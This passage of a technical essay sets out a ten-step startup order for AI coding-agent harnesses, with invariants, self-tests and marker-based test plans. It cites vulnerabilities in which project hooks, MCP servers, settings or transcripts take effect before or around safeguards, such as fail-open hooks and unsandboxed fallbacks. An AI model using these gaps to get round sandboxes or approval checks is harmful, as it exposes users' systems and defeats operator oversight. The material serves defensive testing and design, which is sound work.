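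Anthropic's sandbox runtime already does some of this. It can start all of Claude Code inside file and network limits, and it blocks writes to the project's Git hooks and MCP file. It has its own ordering problem on Linux, where it grants write access only to paths that already exist, so users have to create Claude Code's configuration paths before the first launch.

Step 2 can go wrong if an old policy controls how the harness fetches a new one. To guard against this, Claude Code immediately applies most of its saved copy of the organisation's policy but holds back proxy addresses, server addresses and credentials until the server confirms them, according to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*. Otherwise a saved address could redirect the request meant to check it.

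### Five rules for every step

The sequence should keep to five *invariants*, which are conditions that hold in every state:

1. No input has any effect until every safeguard that governs it is active.
2. A less trusted source can tighten a safeguard but never loosen it.
3. The bytes that the harness uses are the bytes that someone approved.
4. Every resumed session, update and late-loaded extension passes the same gates as a first launch.
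5. If a safeguard is missing, everything it governs stays off.

The last rule follows from the ordering requirement, A(s) < E(i). Input i can take effect only after safeguard s starts, so if s never starts, i must never take effect. The harness must therefore stop if the log or the outer restrictions fail to start, because they govern everything. If a sandbox that governs only MCP servers fails to start, the harness can keep running with those servers off.

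A resumed session is a new process, so it begins at step 1. An updated project or a new extension goes back to step 6 and stays inactive until it passes step 8. If the organisation tightens its policy during a session, the harness can add another layer of restrictions immediately. A looser policy takes effect only at the next launch, because a running process can't remove a layer.

Claude Code only partly follows this. It has a hook event that fires when a settings or skill file changes during a session, and the hook can block the change. But Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* notes that Claude Code checks the organisation's minimum version only when a session starts. A session left open for weeks can keep running a version the organisation has since banned.

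### The self-test and the readiness record

Step 5 comes from *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents. Its deployment checklist includes a startup self-test of policy loading, validators (code that checks tool calls), sandbox settings, logging and outgoing connection rules. The system then writes a signed *readiness record* to the audit log, containing a hash of the policy, the list of tools and the decoding parameters, which control how the model chooses each word. The survey describes this in two sentences and reports no experiment, so most of the design still has to be worked out.

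The harness should test the safeguards by attempting something forbidden. It could try to open a planted file in a forbidden folder, connect to a blocked test address, or submit a command that a deny rule covers. Reading the settings back would be a poor test, because a sandbox can be enabled in the settings but never have started.

Each test should pair a forbidden attempt with a permitted one. If the harness can't open the planted file, the sandbox may be working, or the file may be missing. If the harness can open an identical file, planted at the same time in a separate test folder that the restrictions allow, then a missing file or a broken test is a less likely explanation for the failure.

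A record signed at step 5 would also be incomplete, since the harness hasn't yet determined which extensions will start. It makes sense to sign one record after the self-test and another just before step 10. The second would add the hashes of the extensions and the number of the latest log entry. The log service should sign both records so that a hostile hook can't use the key. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also recommend keeping the log on another machine, where agents and tools can't modify it.

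Each log entry should come from the component that performs the action. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoTrias, a system that lets coding agents improve programs and keeps its list of running tasks this way. Only a hook can write to the list, and it records events that only the runtime can produce, such as an agent starting or stopping, rather than what agents report about themselves. In a harness, the function that starts a process should likewise record the start.

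### One project, started three ways

Suppose a developer downloads a project with one session-start hook, which runs `setup.sh`, and one MCP server, which runs `issues.js`. The harness completes steps 1 to 5 without opening the project folder. At step 6 it copies the settings and both scripts, hashes the copies and lists the hook and the server. At step 7 the developer trusts the project, approves the hook and refuses the server.

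Datadog Security Labs found that in Codex, only the hook got a second review after the developer trusted the project. In the sequence described here, both the hook and the server need one. At step 8, the hook runs in its sandbox from the private copy, and the server stays off. There is no saved state to load, so the harness accepts the first prompt.

The same project behaves differently in a headless run on a stranger's proposed change, and in a session that the developer resumes after an update:

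| | First launch | Headless run | Resumed session |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Nothing yet | A stranger edited `issues.js` | A colleague edited `setup.sh` |
| Who decides at step 7 | The developer | The operator, through a list of approved hashes kept outside the project | The developer, about the hook only |
| Hook | Approved, so it runs | On the list, so it runs | Waits for a new approval |
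| MCP server | Refused, so it stays off | Not on the list, so it stays off | Still refused |
| Saved state | None | None | Checked, then loaded with the stricter of the saved mode and current policy |

According to Sergey, headless runs of Claude Code never show the trust prompt and start the project's servers anyway. In the proposed sequence, the run instead continues without the project's servers, or stops if the operator has marked one of them as required.

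The unchanged hook is still a risk in the headless run. If `setup.sh` installs the project's libraries, it will install whatever the stranger's version of the project lists. The script's hash stays the same, so only the hook's sandbox limits what those libraries can do. The operator could also hash the list of libraries along with the script.

### Testing with harmless markers

A tester can build a project in which every input leaves a visible trace and does nothing else. The three ways an input takes effect need different markers:

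- For code, a *marker program* records its name, the time and the process that started it, then exits. The tester puts one wherever a project can name a program, such as a hook, an MCP server or a Git setting.
- For settings, the project asks for a looser value than the user chose, and the tester checks which value the harness applied.
- For text, an instruction file contains a random string. A stand-in for the model service records each request, which shows whether and when the string arrived.

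From outside the harness, the tester also traces every process and file read, extending the method Sonar used on Claude Code. The run fails if a marker appears before the entry recording that its safeguard is active.

The evidence has to come from somewhere the agent can't influence. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) follow this principle in HarnessAudit, a framework for checking everything an agent does during a task. It logs each tool call and resource access, takes snapshots before and after the run, and keeps the scoring rules hidden until the run ends. Its 210 tasks provide little evidence about order, though, because only 76 of the 3,094 rules about permitted actions (about 2.5%) concern sequencing or authorisation.

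State left over from one test run can spoil the next, for example if the harness has saved the tester's decision to trust the folder. *MCPHunt* (2026), which tests how agents move data between MCP servers, restarts all its servers before each task and resets the workspace, including the file where one server stores its memory. A startup test should also reset trust records, saved approvals and transcripts, except those it is testing.

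A marker that never appears may be broken rather than blocked, so the tester should repeat each run with the safeguard off and confirm that the marker appears. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) gives on and off settings for ten kinds of safeguard. For example, it tests project trust in Codex by switching the project between trusted and untrusted while keeping the approval and sandbox settings fixed. Changing one safeguard at a time shows which one stopped the marker.

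Approval prompts can hide a missing safeguard, because the tester may refuse an action that nothing else would have stopped. *HarnessSafe* (2026) is a benchmark of 328 cases about skills and other things that persist in a harness. It runs each harness in the most permissive non-interactive mode the harness supports, because operators often approve routine actions in advance. Startup tests should cover that mode as well as the default one.

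### Forty-eight cases

Trying every kind of input on every route into a session gives a basic set of tests. With six routes and eight kinds of input, there are 6 × 8 = 48 cases. The names in the table mark examples from earlier, including both bugs and design choices:

| Input | First launch | Headless run | Resume | New worktree | Update | Change during a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and environment variables | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | – | – | – | Claude Code |
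| Git configuration | Claude Code, Hermes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Package and setup files | Claude Code | – | – | Cursor | – | – |
| Hooks | Claude Code | – | – | Claude Code | Hermes and others | – |
| MCP servers | Claude Code | Claude Code | – | – | Cursor | – |
| Skills | – | Claude Code | – | – | – | Claude Code |
| Instruction files | Pi | – | – | – | – | – |
| Transcripts and memory | – | – | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | – | – | – |

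Sixteen of the 48 cells have an example. A dash may only mean that nobody has looked, so it doesn't show that the combination is safe. Claude Code appears most often, partly because researchers have studied it most.

Testing one input at a time misses failures that two inputs cause together. The project that approved its own MCP server combined a settings entry with a server definition, and either would have been harmless alone. Eight kinds of input make 28 pairs, so testing every pair on all six routes adds 168 cases.

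The tester should also force failures at each of the ten steps, killing the responsible component in one run and delaying it in another. The harness passes if it stops or leaves out the affected inputs, and no marker appears early. The 48 basic cases would require 48 × 10 × 2 = 960 runs. At a minute each, they would take 16 hours on one machine, which is reasonable before a release but too slow for every code change.

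Testing with delays can reveal problems that testing with crashes doesn't. When a developer signs in to Claude Code on a machine with no saved policy, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the organisation's policy, according to Anthropic. If the policy hasn't arrived by then, the session opens while the download continues, and the restrictions apply a little later. A test with a fast connection would miss this gap, but delaying the reply by six seconds would expose it.

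### What tracing misses

A trace, like Sonar's log, covers only one run on one machine. It can prove that a harness broke the ordering requirement, but even many clean traces can't prove that the harness will never break it. Tracing also slows the harness down, which can hide a race condition or create one.

A process trace would miss some effects. In Claude Code, a plugin can register JavaScript functions as hooks, and Anthropic explains that these run inside Claude Code's own process, so no new process appears when one runs. A trace would show that Claude Code had read the plugin's file, but not when it called the function. Only a marker inside the function or a log entry from the harness would show when the call happened.

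*Model checking* deals with part of this problem. An engineer writes a precise description of the state machine, and a program explores every state that the description allows. Suppose the description has ten steps, five safeguards that are each on or off, and eight inputs that are each unread, read, approved or active. The number of combinations is at most

10 × 2⁵ × 4⁸ = 20,971,520

A checking program can quickly search 21 million states for any in which an input is active and one of its safeguards is off. If it finds one, it prints the events that led there, such as a developer pressing Enter while the policy was still loading. People are bad at imagining such sequences, particularly when a crash or an update happens halfway through.

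The checker's result applies only to the model. If a programmer adds a Git call at startup without adding it to the model, the checker will still report no violations. Testers can reduce this risk by comparing each trace with the model and failing any run that contains an event the model doesn't allow. An unexpected Git process would then cause the test to fail even if it did no harm. The comparison can't detect events from code that the tests don't run.

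### Stopping, or carrying on with less

Claude Code's hooks fail open by default. If a hook that should check a command has a mistyped path, crashes or times out, Claude Code logs the problem and leaves the decision to its normal permission rules, so the command can run without the hook's check. An exit code of 1, the usual Unix sign of failure, doesn't block the command either, and the hook has to exit with code 2 to do so.

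Since version 2.1.295, the author of a hook can set Claude Code to block the action if the hook fails. But if a session-start hook with this setting fails, Claude Code only shows an error notice and the session continues. A self-test written as a session-start hook therefore can't stop a session by crashing.

The default can also depend on the machine. On Windows without Git Bash, a failed hook can block the command it was checking. According to Anthropic, a hook that relies on this behavior stops blocking once someone installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash, which few people would expect.

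Continuing after a failure is a sensible default for a hook that formats code, since a broken formatter shouldn't halt work. But Claude Code can't distinguish a formatter from a security check unless someone labels them. In the ten-step sequence, the policy lists which hooks are safeguards, and only those block when they fail.

Sandboxes involve the same choice. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless a setting makes Claude Code refuse to start. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the standard security policy prevents the sandbox program from isolating anything until an administrator adds a profile, so on a new machine Claude Code would run commands unsandboxed after a warning by default, or not start under the stricter setting.

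Cursor's command-line agent falls back on a list of permitted commands when its sandbox is unavailable, according to users in *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, a thread on Cursor's forum. The list is better than no restriction, but it doesn't replace a sandbox, because a permitted build command can run whatever the project's build file contains.

A safer form of restricted operation removes the inputs that the missing safeguard governs. Claude Code's bare mode comes close. Anthropic says it starts without hooks, skills, plugins, MCP servers, memory or CLAUDE.md. This also makes it a useful baseline for tests, since test markers placed in any of those should not appear. But a company that uses a hook as a safeguard would need to check that bare mode doesn't remove that hook too. Another option is to pause the tools that change things and let the agent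 only simulate its actions, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest for agents that behave oddly.

Failing closed is most disruptive when a safeguard depends on a network. An organisation can make Claude Code fetch a fresh policy at every launch and exit if the download fails. If Anthropic's server is unreachable, nobody covered by that policy can start Claude Code. Anthropic exempts the login commands so that a developer whose credentials have expired can sign in again and fetch the policy. The rule also doesn't cover sessions that use another company's model service, which start without fetching the policy. A policy file on each machine avoids both problems, though it is harder to update.

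The other steps should add little time, since Sandlock needed only milliseconds to apply its restrictions. The extra prompts are a greater burden, but hashing each hook and server separately helps limit them. If a project has five hooks and servers in total and one of them changes each week, the developer answers one prompt a week instead of five.

Automated runs will break more often, because any change to an approved script stops it from running until someone reviews the new version. Operators will be tempted to approve new hashes automatically, which would defeat the check. They will need fewer reviews if they keep the scripts for automated runs in a separate repository, where strangers can't propose changes and ordinary project work doesn't touch them.
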